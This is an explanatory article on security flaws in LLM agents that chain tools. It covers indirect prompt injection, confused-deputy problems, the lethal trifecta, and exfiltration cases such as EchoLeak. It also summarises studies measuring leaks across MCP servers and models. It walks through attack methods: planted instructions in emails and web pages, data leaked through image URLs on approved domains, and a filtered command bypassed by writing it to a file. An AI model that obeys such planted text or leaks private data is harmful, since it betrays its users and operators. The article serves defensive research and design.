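# Tool-Chaining and Data-Flow Vulnerabilities in LLM Agents

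## What is an LLM agent, and how does data pass between its tools?

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task. On its own, a language model only produces text, by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A tool is a function that brings new information into that text or turns the text into an action, for example by searching a customer database, reading a file or sending an email. Companies use agents in areas including customer support, software development, healthcare and human resources. An agent carries the output of one tool into its next call, so tools that are safe individually can cause harm when combined.

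The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agentic LLM as a model plus a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness assembles the text the model reads, runs the tools and tracks the state of the task. The model cannot access a database or a mailbox directly. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a request, and ordinary code carries it out. Every harmful action by an agent therefore passes through code where a developer could have placed a check.

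### The agent loop

One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model either answers or picks a tool. If it picks one, it writes the tool's name and the arguments, meaning the values that the function needs.
3. The harness reads this request and runs the function.
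4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. All the text in front of the model at a given moment is its context.
5. The model reads the longer context and chooses again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it.

The model never sees the code of a tool. It sees a schema, which is a short description of the tool and of the arguments it accepts, and later it sees the result. Take a shop whose support agent has two tools, `list_orders` and `track_parcel`. In the format of Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the schema for the second tool could look like this:

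```json
{
  "name": "track_parcel",
  "description": "Get the delivery status of a parcel.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "tracking_number": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["tracking_number"]
  }
}
```

Customer 4471 signs in and asks, "Where is my parcel?" In this invented example the agent makes two calls.

| Call | Tool | Arguments from the model | Result from the harness |
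|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_orders` | `customer_id: "4471"` | `item: "desk lamp"`, `tracking_number: "TRK8830"` |
| 2 | `track_parcel` | `tracking_number: "TRK8830"` | `status: "at depot"`, `courier_note: "No answer at door. Will retry Friday."` |

The model then writes that the lamp is at the depot and that the courier will try again on Friday.

The customer didn't supply the tracking number. The model copied it from the first call's result into the second call, which makes the two calls a tool chain. The schema only requires the tracking number to be a string, so another customer's number would also fit. The courier's note is free text written by someone outside the shop, and it went into the same context as everything else.

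*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways one tool can depend on another. In a direct dependency, the model takes a value from one tool's result and writes it into the next call, as it did with the tracking number. In an indirect dependency, one tool stores data somewhere, called a carrier, and another tool reads it later. The customer's file would be a carrier if the support agent saved the courier's note there and a billing agent read it a week later. Databases, search indexes and an agent's long-term memory can also be carriers.

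A chain starts at a source, which is a point where data enters the agent. The courier's note is an untrusted source because an outsider controls its wording, and the order list is a private source. The chain ends at a sink, which is a call through which data can do harm, such as running code, changing a record or sending a message out. Neither of the shop's two tools can do much harm this way, but a `send_email` or `issue_refund` tool could. Exfiltration means moving private data to someone who is not entitled to it.

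### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools written by other companies. The industry's common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, defines one message that a harness sends to get a server's list of tools and another that it sends to call one of them. Each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, much like `track_parcel` above. MCP is widely used. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits.

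The July 2026 version also changed how data passes between calls. Earlier versions let a client and a server keep a session open. Now each request is independent, and a server that needs to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. The protocol's maintainers prefer this because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool. However, the link between two calls is now often a string in the model's context, and the model can copy the wrong string or one supplied by an attacker.

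### Why an agent is unlike a fixed program

In a conventional order-tracking program, a developer decides in advance to look up the order first and the parcel second, and which fields to pass between the two lookups. Anyone who reads the code can list its possible paths. In an agent, the model makes those decisions at run time. Wu and colleagues note that the sequence of calls can vary from run to run even when the inputs are similar. If a customer has three open orders, the same support agent might track all three parcels, track only the newest, or ask which one the customer means, so testing one run covers only one of these paths.

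The other difference is that a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains this by comparison with attacks on SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program fixes the command first and passes the user's text separately, so the database engine can't read the text as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the courier's note as tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them.

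Developers can label outside content as data. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises them to deliver such content only inside tool results, because the company trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there, and to format it as a quoted string in JSON where possible. Anthropic says the quoting makes it unambiguous that the text is data. That is true for a program that parses JSON, but the model reads the quotation marks and the words between them in the same way. David C thinks all such measures impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not make one. The labels probably lower an attacker's chances, but they cannot give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. Anthropic's page also recommends restricting the model's access so that a successful attack does little damage, which suggests that the company does not rely on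 labels alone.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. In a direct attack, the person talking to the agent is the attacker. A customer might tell the support agent that he is a manager and ask for somebody else's orders. In an indirect attack, the user is honest and a third party has planted text in something the agent will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Anyone who can write in the courier's note field can put text into the agent's context, without having an account with the shop or speaking to the agent.

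Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Egress* that some harnesses fetch a preview of any link that comes up in conversation, which adds the page's title and description to the context without the user asking for them.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) gives an example of why such attacks are hard to block. Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. While looking for the payment, the agent reads a transaction from Eve that includes a note written as if by Alice, with a request to send Eve $1,500. Both payments would use the same tool and the same amount, and would differ only in the recipient. A rule that allows or forbids all money transfers will therefore either let Eve's payment through or block Bob's.

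### The confused deputy, and whose authority the agent uses

Security engineers knew this kind of failure long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a lightly altered story from a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write there.

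Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two parties, the company and the user, and no way of stating which one it was using for a given file. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who could not write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to hand over. An agent resembles the compiler, since it holds the authority of its operator or user and takes text from people who have neither. Lan and colleagues see one difference: the agent's confusion is over what its user intended, where the compiler's was over whom it was serving. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. (The phrase also has a narrower use. In Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* it refers to a particular attack on servers that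 stand between a client and another company's service, in which the attacker obtains access without the user's proper consent.)

What a confused agent can do depends on whose permissions it uses. If the support agent acts under the user's identity, the order system receives customer 4471's credentials and refuses requests for anyone else's orders, whatever argument the model writes. If the agent acts under a service account, an identity that belongs to the software and often has wider access than the user, the order system will return orders for any customer number. Only the model's choice of argument then keeps other people's orders out of the conversation.

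MCP allows both arrangements. In *Why MCP security is different*, a practitioner's post from before the July 2026 version, Schneider complained that a server cannot tell which user is behind a request. Under the current specification, credentials accompany each request, and a server can offer different tools to different callers. Its advice on identifiers such as the basket number is close to Hardy's point. It says that "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call. This advice is not binding, and it does little if the harness presents the same service account for every customer, because every request then comes from one caller who is allowed to open every basket.

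Acting under the user's identity is mainly a protection against direct attacks. It would not have helped Alice, who has every right to send $1,500 from her own account, and Eve's note tries to borrow exactly that right. For such cases David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that had just read Eve's note could then do only what Eve could do. The rule is simple to state but costly to follow, since reading other people's text and then acting for the user is most of what people want agents for. (The kind of data that an agent can reach also changes the risk, whichever identity it uses.)

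### Two measures of a defence

Researchers usually test a defence by running an agent on a set of tasks with and without planted attacks. Two rates matter most:

- attack success rate = attack attempts in which the attacker's goal was achieved ÷ all attack attempts
- benign success rate = ordinary tasks completed without an attack present ÷ all ordinary tasks

Neither the attack success rate nor the benign success rate is enough to judge a defence on its own. A harness that blocked every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero, but the support agent inside it could not look up a parcel. An agent with no defence may complete nearly every task and also obey nearly every attacker. A low attack success rate can also come from a weak model that tries to follow the planted instruction and fails. Because agents fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to security, a defence's effect on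 normal tasks is the difference between the agent's benign success rate with the defence and without it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for agents, calls the second measure "benign utility" and adds a third, "utility under attack". This is the share of attack cases in which the agent still completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. In the example of Alice's refund, the agent may pay Eve, pay nobody or pay Bob. The last two outcomes are equally good by the attack success rate, and only utility under attack distinguishes them. Recent work such as *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a defence that operates outside the model, still uses the same three measures.

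The attack success rate also depends on how the researcher scores it. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) argues that a test must check the arguments of a call as well as the name of the tool. A scorer that checked only for a money transfer would count a correct payment to Bob as a successful attack. Shaw also requires evidence that the planted text reached the agent, since an attack that never arrived doesn't test the defence.

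An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports "Success@N", the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds. If each attempt had a 2% chance and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Shaw therefore distinguishes a static attacker, who does not know which defence is in place, from an adaptive one, who knows the defence and writes the planted text to get around it. Shaw holds that any claim of robustness must be based on the adaptive attacker.

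## How can tools that are safe one at a time be unsafe together?

Many agent frameworks check tools one call at a time, looking at what the tool can read, what it can change and who may call it. Every tool can pass while a chain of them breaks the company's rules, because the check ignores the data that moves between calls. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends web requests. Each is acceptable alone, but together they let an agent read an internal document and post it to an outside server.

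### Tools as a graph

Such combinations are easier to find on a graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them. Each tool and each carrier is a point. An arrow runs from A to B if data from A could end up in B. The data may not take that path in every run, because the model can route data differently each time.

On the graph, a direct flow is a single arrow, like the one from `list_orders` to `track_parcel`. An indirect flow passes through a carrier. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that has to find a patch for a software bug. It searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. The web address passes directly from the search tool to the download tool, but the downloaded code reaches the last tool through the file. The final call may contain only a file name, so a check on its arguments would not detect the outsider's code.

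A data-flow vulnerability is a path on this graph from an untrusted or private source to a sink that nobody authorised. If A is the set of (source, sink) pairs that the operator has approved, it is any path

source → … → sink, where (source, sink) is not in A.

This definition is useful only if a sink is a particular argument of a call. A shop may well approve order details in the body of an email to the customer who placed the order, but it would not approve a stranger's text in the recipient field.

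### A support agent with four tools

Suppose that the shop gives its support agent these tools:

- `get_order` returns the customer's name, address, items and prices. It is a private source.
- `search_help` searches the shop's help articles, which include answers posted by other customers. It is an untrusted source.
- `fill_template` puts text into a standard letter.
- `send_email` takes an address and a message. It is the sink.

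To keep the graph small, we assume that the harness takes the order number from the customer's login and that the agent searches the help articles using only the customer's own words. Four paths then lead from a source to the email tool.

| Path | Intended use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` → `send_email` | Tell the customer when the lamp will arrive | Order details go to the wrong person |
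| `get_order` → `fill_template` → `send_email` | The same, in a standard letter | The same |
| `search_help` → `send_email` | Send instructions for returning a lamp | An outsider's text goes out in the shop's name, or supplies the address |
| `search_help` → `fill_template` → `send_email` | The same, in a standard letter | The same |

Every path has a legitimate use, so the shop can't forbid them all. The worst outcome, theft of order details by an outsider, also needs two paths at once. An attacker posts a help answer that contains planted instructions. The agent then takes the address from the help answer and the message from the order, and puts both in one `send_email` call. Someone who followed only the order data would see what looks like a normal delivery email to an unfamiliar address.

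The attacker could also settle for phishing by getting a fraudulent link into an email from the shop. Even without an attacker, the agent could reveal too much. The next table shows which of these harms remain when the shop removes one tool.

| Tool removed | Paths left | Theft of order details | Phishing in the shop's name | Accidental oversharing of order details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
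| `get_order` | 2 | No | Possible | No |
| `search_help` | 2 | No | No | Possible |
| `fill_template` | 2 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| `send_email` | 0 | No | No | No |

The number of paths is a poor measure of risk. Removing the template tool halves that number but prevents nothing, because the model can write the same letter itself. The table also depends on what each tool returns. If `get_order` included the courier's free-text note, it would return untrusted data as well as private data, and removing `search_help` would no longer prevent theft.

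### Leaks without an attacker

Customer 4471 bought the desk lamp as a birthday present for her sister, and asks the agent to email her sister the delivery date. The agent looks up the order, fills in the standard delivery email and sends it. The email names the item and the price, so it spoils the surprise. This happens even though the customer asked for the email, the agent was allowed to read the order, and no attacker was involved.

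*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious version, in which an agent has to prepare a summary for executives. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The company allows each call, but it never allowed salary data to go out by email. Jiang and colleagues call this "permission laundering", because the data seems to lose its restrictions once the agent has rewritten it or mixed it with something else.

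In tests, current agents often give tools private data that the tools don't need. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents benign business tasks on simulated company systems, recorded every argument the agents wrote, and compared each call with a table of the facts each tool needed. For example, a patient's symptom belongs in the clinical record, but the payment tool doesn't need it. On the tasks written to involve private data, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. But they also put private facts into internal tickets in about 51% of the instances where the ticket didn't need them, and into handoff messages to other teams in about 35%. Private facts repeatedly leaked through free-text fields, such as notes. These fields accept anything, so on the graph they have an arrow from every source the agent has read.

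An agent can even reveal something that no tool returned, by inferring it from several results. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks for help with an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job, and says so in a report that goes to the employee's manager. Across 1,000 similar synthetic cases, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The researchers built every case so that the pieces would support such a conclusion, and they say that the result does not estimate how often this happens in real use. It does suggest that a model given the pieces will usually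 disclose the conclusion.

This is hard to represent in the graph because the sensitive fact doesn't come from any one source. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the problem to an old one in databases, where someone can work out a protected record from a series of individually harmless queries. It concludes that permissions have to cover whole workflows and the information derived in them. A graph can represent that derived information only if it treats whatever the model writes as coming from everything the model has read.

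### Why nobody can review every chain by hand

With n tools, there are n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered chains of three distinct tools. For 50 tools, that is 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600. A reviewer who spent one minute on each chain would need 1,960 hours, about a year of full-time work. There are more than 5.5 million chains of four. Adding one tool to the 50 creates another 7,350 chains of three. These counts exclude chains that repeat a tool.

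A set of three tools can fail even though every pair in it passes review. Reviewing only pairs would miss these failures, although it looks more practical because 50 tools form only 2,450 ordered pairs. For example, the theft in the shop needs `search_help`, `get_order` and `send_email`, and no two of them are enough. Schneider and colleagues give another example, in which each tool may run only in certain zones of a company network. If the first tool may run in zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C, every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

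For the other rules in their system, checking pairs is enough, partly because the rules are strict. One of them rejects any combination of confidential data with a tool that sends data outside. This rule would catch the theft, but if the shop classed orders as confidential, it would also stop the shop from emailing customers about their orders.

Software can list the possible paths between tools. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that starts from each dangerous sink and works backwards to the tools that could feed it. Of the 365 vulnerabilities they confirmed, 302 needed more than one tool. But a program can't determine which paths a company meant to allow, so a person has to judge them. All tool results share the model's context, so almost any result can reach almost any free-text argument, and the list may still be long.

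### The lethal trifecta

A simpler test is to check what an agent can do, without tracing individual paths. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three. A single MCP server can provide all of them. The official server for GitHub, a site where developers keep code, could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could leak private data.

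The shop's agent has all three capabilities, and the table of removed tools shows that removing any one of order lookup, help search or email prevents the theft, which is consistent with Willison's view. But the test is stricter than necessary. If the harness always filled in the customer's registered email address, a planted help answer could not redirect the message, even though the agent would still have all three capabilities. Willison would probably reply that tools can communicate in so many ways that closing one offers little protection, and the cases below mostly support him.

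A bigger limitation is that the trifecta only covers leaks. Suppose the shop replaces `send_email` with a tool that issues refunds. A planted help answer could now cause a fraudulent refund, and a planted instruction could make a database tool delete customer records, without either attack sending any data out. In the earlier example of Alice's refund, Eve wanted $1,500, not Alice's data. Microsoft (2025) lists "unintended actions" separately from data exfiltration, with examples such as running an attacker's commands under the user's permissions. Willison presented the trifecta as a warning about stolen data. A developer who mistook it for a complete checklist could approve an agent that reads strangers' emails and can wipe the customer database, as long as it couldn't send anything out.

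Meta has a broader version, the Agents Rule of Two. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can "change state or communicate externally". The last property includes refunds and deletions. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most severe consequences, and less severe ones are still possible. For example, a support agent with help search and email but no order lookup satisfies the rule, yet it could still send customers a phishing link. Neither test covers the sister's spoiled birthday present, because no untrusted content was involved.

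### Unnoticed sinks

Without `send_email`, the shop's agent had no path to a sink, but only if the listed tools were the only ways to send data out. Any software that opens a web address can also send data, including a tool that fetches web pages and may look read-only. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, opening a link sends the full address to the website, and websites commonly log the addresses they receive. An address that ends in `?q=desk+lamp` tells the site's owner that somebody searched for a desk lamp. If a model writes a customer's street there instead, the owner learns the street as soon as anything opens the address.

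An agent can leak data without calling a tool. Microsoft lists two ways this can happen: through images in the agent's reply, which a browser loads automatically, and through links, which need a click. It adds that an agent can leak a single bit by calling or not calling a tool, if the attacker can observe the difference. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that Telegram and Slack fetch previews of links in messages, so data can leave as soon as the agent replies. Apps that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages, a partial remedy that Willison (2024) passes on from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The harness previews described earlier pose the opposite risk, because they bring an outsider's text in.

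Lan and colleagues measured how often a malicious web page could make an agent leak data through a web request. They used Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and ran it on their own machines. The agent had secret data in its context and a tool for making web requests. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page, and the harness automatically added the page's text to the context. The researchers planted an instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, and delivered the page either directly or through redirects. The instruction was to send the secret either in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs, and recorded what arrived at a server they controlled.

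Requests reached that server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%, and in none of the 120 control runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked harmless, so checking only the replies would have missed nearly all of these attacks. Splitting the secret across several requests lowered the success rate to between 60% and 90%, depending on the set-up, compared with 97% to 100% for a single request. It also made the leak harder to spot, because sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of the split runs and in 97% of the others.

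The team then tried several defences against one of the most successful attacks, with 30 runs each. A firm instruction in the system prompt to treat web content as data reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%. Tags labelling the outside text as untrusted made no difference on their own, but combining them with the instruction lowered the rate to 57%. A list of permitted domains, enforced in ordinary code, stopped every leak, although the model still attempted the request in all 30 runs. These results may not hold for other models.

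The 88% figure comes from one small model with a minimal system prompt and the secret already in its context, so it is not an estimate for commercial agents. Lan and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but did not test any. Jiang and colleagues tested newer models with their own attacks. Without a defence, 68% of these succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and 25% against the later Sonnet 4.6. The two studies used attacks too different for a direct comparison, but newer models do not seem to be consistently more vulnerable.

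The domain list worked in the experiment, where the attacker's domain was plainly not on it. But the list fails if a permitted site forwards requests to other addresses, which is how data could get out of Microsoft's Copilot.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In 2025 the security group Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract this data by sending one email, a flaw it named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account. Copilot could not send email or write to an outside server, yet the attack worked as follows:

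1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like instructions to a human colleague, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the planted instructions. Its reply includes an image whose web address contains sensitive information from the context. Copilot normally removed outside links from replies, but its filter did not recognise every way of writing them.
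4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The browser would have refused an unknown domain, but the address points to a Microsoft Teams service on the list of approved domains.
5. The Teams service fetches whatever address it receives, and so delivers the information to the attacker's server.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or click on anything. The attack still depended on the employee asking Copilot something for which it would retrieve the email, and the team made that more likely by covering many topics in one long message.

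On the graph, the mailbox is both an untrusted and a private source, and the path runs from there through the model's context, the reply, the browser and the Teams service to the attacker. A review of Copilot's tools would have found only a search function, because the browser and the Teams service are not the agent's tools. Both were working normally. A developer who draws such a graph must therefore include the programs that display the agent's output and any approved site that fetches URLs on request.

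According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and it was publicly disclosed on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. The attack therefore worked on a widely used product, but no theft is known. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft also treated the flaw as critical.

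This kind of exit has been hard to close for good. In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had taken steps to block image-based leaks using fixed rules, and that it looks for variants of each reported flaw. In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes an attack that again used an image to carry data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. This time the victim had to click a link to Microsoft's own site, which passed the attacker's instructions to Copilot as a search query. Copilot's safeguard disabled the image only after the reply was complete, and the browser had already requested it by then. Bing's image search, another approved service, forwarded the request to the attacker. Varonis notes that the attack needed all three weaknesses, which Microsoft has fixed. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*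 (2026), Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw in August 2026, also found by Varonis, that let attackers extract data with a crafted web address.

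## How common are exploitable tool chains in real agents?

Researchers who search published agent code and public tool servers usually find exploitable chains. Wu and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular open-source agents, and most of these vulnerabilities involved several tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed chains on 9 of 100 randomly chosen MCP servers. Both teams worked from published code, so their figures don't directly cover agents that companies run privately on customer and employee data.

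The results also depend on who the attacker is. An outsider who plants text in a web page needs the agent to read the text and act on it. A malicious user can ask the agent directly for what they want, and someone who writes a malicious tool already has code inside the agent.

### Ordinary tools fed bad data

Wu and colleagues looked for chains of honest tools that end in a dangerous call. Their 20 applications had 998 tools between them, and each application had at least 2,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. Their program, ChainFuzzer, works in four steps:

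1. It finds sinks in the code. It looks for calls that run a system command, run program code, request a web address, fill in a page template or query an SQL database. A tool counts as a sink only if its own input can reach the dangerous argument, so a tool that always runs the same fixed command is left out.
2. It works backwards from each sink to build chains. It links two tools wherever their code and schemas would allow a direct or indirect dependency. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would need.
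3. It gets the agent to run each chain. A language model writes a request that spells out the steps, compares the agent's calls with the intended ones, and rewrites the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row.
4. It adds harmful test input, either in the user's message or in content that a tool reads, and checks what happens at the sink.

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. ChainFuzzer found 199 sink tools, built 2,388 candidate chains and produced reliable requests for 2,213 of them. This led to the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed several tools. The search took an average of 3.4 hours per application, and the first vulnerability turned up after about 19 minutes.

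| What the last tool does | Harmful input from the user | Harmful input from content a tool reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a system command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Requests a web address | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Runs program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Queries an SQL database | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Fills in a template | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 225 | 140 | 365 |

Web requests are the only type for which outside content caused more vulnerabilities than users did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to agents often taking web addresses from pages they have read. Such requests can be dangerous because they come from inside the company's network and may reach machines that an outsider can't. The model's refusals gave only partial protection. In a sample of the confirmed vulnerabilities, the initial test input still worked in 18% of trials.

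The 365 vulnerabilities end in only 199 sink tools, so some must share a final tool, and repairing that tool could remove several vulnerabilities at once. The 83% that needed several tools is therefore a share of the routes to a sink, and it could be quite different if calculated as a share of faulty tools.

The requests also told the agents which tools to use and in what order, which an honest user asking for a bug patch would rarely do. Even with such instructions, the agents followed the intended chain in only 27% of runs before ChainFuzzer began rewriting the requests. The 140 vulnerabilities that start from outside content therefore show what can happen if an agent takes a certain path, but not how often it takes that path in normal use.

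The 225 chains that start from the user can be serious vulnerabilities or ordinary features depending on where the agent is installed, which can't be determined by searching the code. Wu and colleagues have in mind an agent that a company hosts remotely. A user who gets that agent to execute a command has broken into the company's machine. If the agent runs on the user's own laptop, they gain nothing, since they could have typed the command themselves.

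Many tool servers accept calls from strangers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers that were live on the internet and found that 91.8% of those it audited lacked OAuth, the usual standard for granting a program access to an account or service. It also counted 687 tools that could run system commands without any access control, so anyone on the internet could use them. Some of these servers may be meant for the public, but giving the public the ability to run system commands seems unlikely to be deliberate.

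### Chains on public tool servers

Zha and colleagues searched a much larger collection of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. Their program reported 27,123 possible vulnerabilities, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain. That is far below the 83% in ChainFuzzer's results. One likely reason is that most of these servers have fewer than ten tools, while the agents Wu and colleagues tested had about 50 each. The two programs also look for different weaknesses and count them differently.

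Most of the 27,123 reports are unchecked proposals from a language model, and Zha and colleagues warn against using them to estimate how common the vulnerabilities are. The random sample of 100 servers is more informative, because analysts set up the software in isolated virtual machines and tried to reproduce all 150 reports. They confirmed 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains.

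The 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers sampled. Given the sample size, the true share of servers with a chain that the program can find and analysts can confirm is probably between 5% and 16%. The share with any exploitable chain is likely to be higher. A version of the program with looser filters led to eight more confirmed chains on the same servers, but also produced many more false alarms, and neither version looked for chains that span multiple servers. The sample also provides little evidence about large servers. Those with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all chain reports, but none of the 20 reports that the analysts checked.

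For each of the 19 confirmed chains, the team also ran the last tool alone, with several kinds of input. The harm did not occur in any of these tests, so the earlier tools were necessary and the chains were not just roundabout ways to reach a tool that was already unsafe.

In one chain, a server had a tool that ran commands but rejected any containing certain forbidden words, and another tool that wrote files. A user who typed a forbidden command got an error, but could have the second tool write the command to a file and the first tool run that file, because the check covered only the command line. In another chain, an agent using a browser server opened an attacker's page, clicked its upload button and sent the attacker a file from the user's disk. The maintainers of a widely used browser server first told the team that this was out of scope, but about two weeks later they changed how the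 server handles uploads.

The analysts called the tools directly, without a language model. Their results show what the tools allow, but a model might refuse to make the same calls.

### Private data sent through permitted tools

ChainFuzzer would not have flagged the theft of order details in the earlier shop example, because sending an email is not one of its five kinds of sink. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of theft. They sorted 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers by their ability to bring in outside text, read private data and send text out. These three abilities closely match Willison's lethal trifecta.

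A language model first labelled the tools from their descriptions, and three reviewers checked the labels. This left 5,666 candidates. The team then had an agent call each one to check whether it worked as described. The tests confirmed at least one of the abilities in 1,062 tools (8.7%), and 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one such tool. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts or access tokens that the team could not easily obtain.

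These 1,062 tools should not be called vulnerable for doing their job, which for an email tool is to read and send email. The team found 128 servers that bring in outside text, 155 that read private data and 96 that send text out, which gives about 1.9 million ways to pick one of each. Only two servers could do all three, so the risk comes mainly from people installing several servers side by side.

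To test whether such combinations work in practice, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, mostly from popular tools. Nine combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used a single Microsoft 365 server. They planted instructions in a web page or an email, then asked the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to read it, as an honest user would. They had set Cursor to run tools without asking for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten trials.

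In total, the attack leaked data in 36 of 100 trials, so "nine of ten" overstates its reliability. Single chains ranged from no leaks to eight. The chain that always failed required scraping a web page, looking up work plans and hiding them in the name of a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to combine unrelated tools. *T-MAP* (2026), which automates the search for attacks on agents, likewise found chains across several servers harder to achieve.

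The choice of model mattered a great deal. The team tested one chain, which fetches a web page, reads a local file and sends an email, with several models in up to five client applications. They used three wordings of the planted text and five trials for each.

| Model | Leaks | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
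| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on the model and that each model behaves similarly in different clients. GPT-4.1 is an exception, leaking in 9 of 15 trials in OpenAI's Codex but only 3 of 60 in the other clients. The client can evidently make a fairly resistant model much less resistant.

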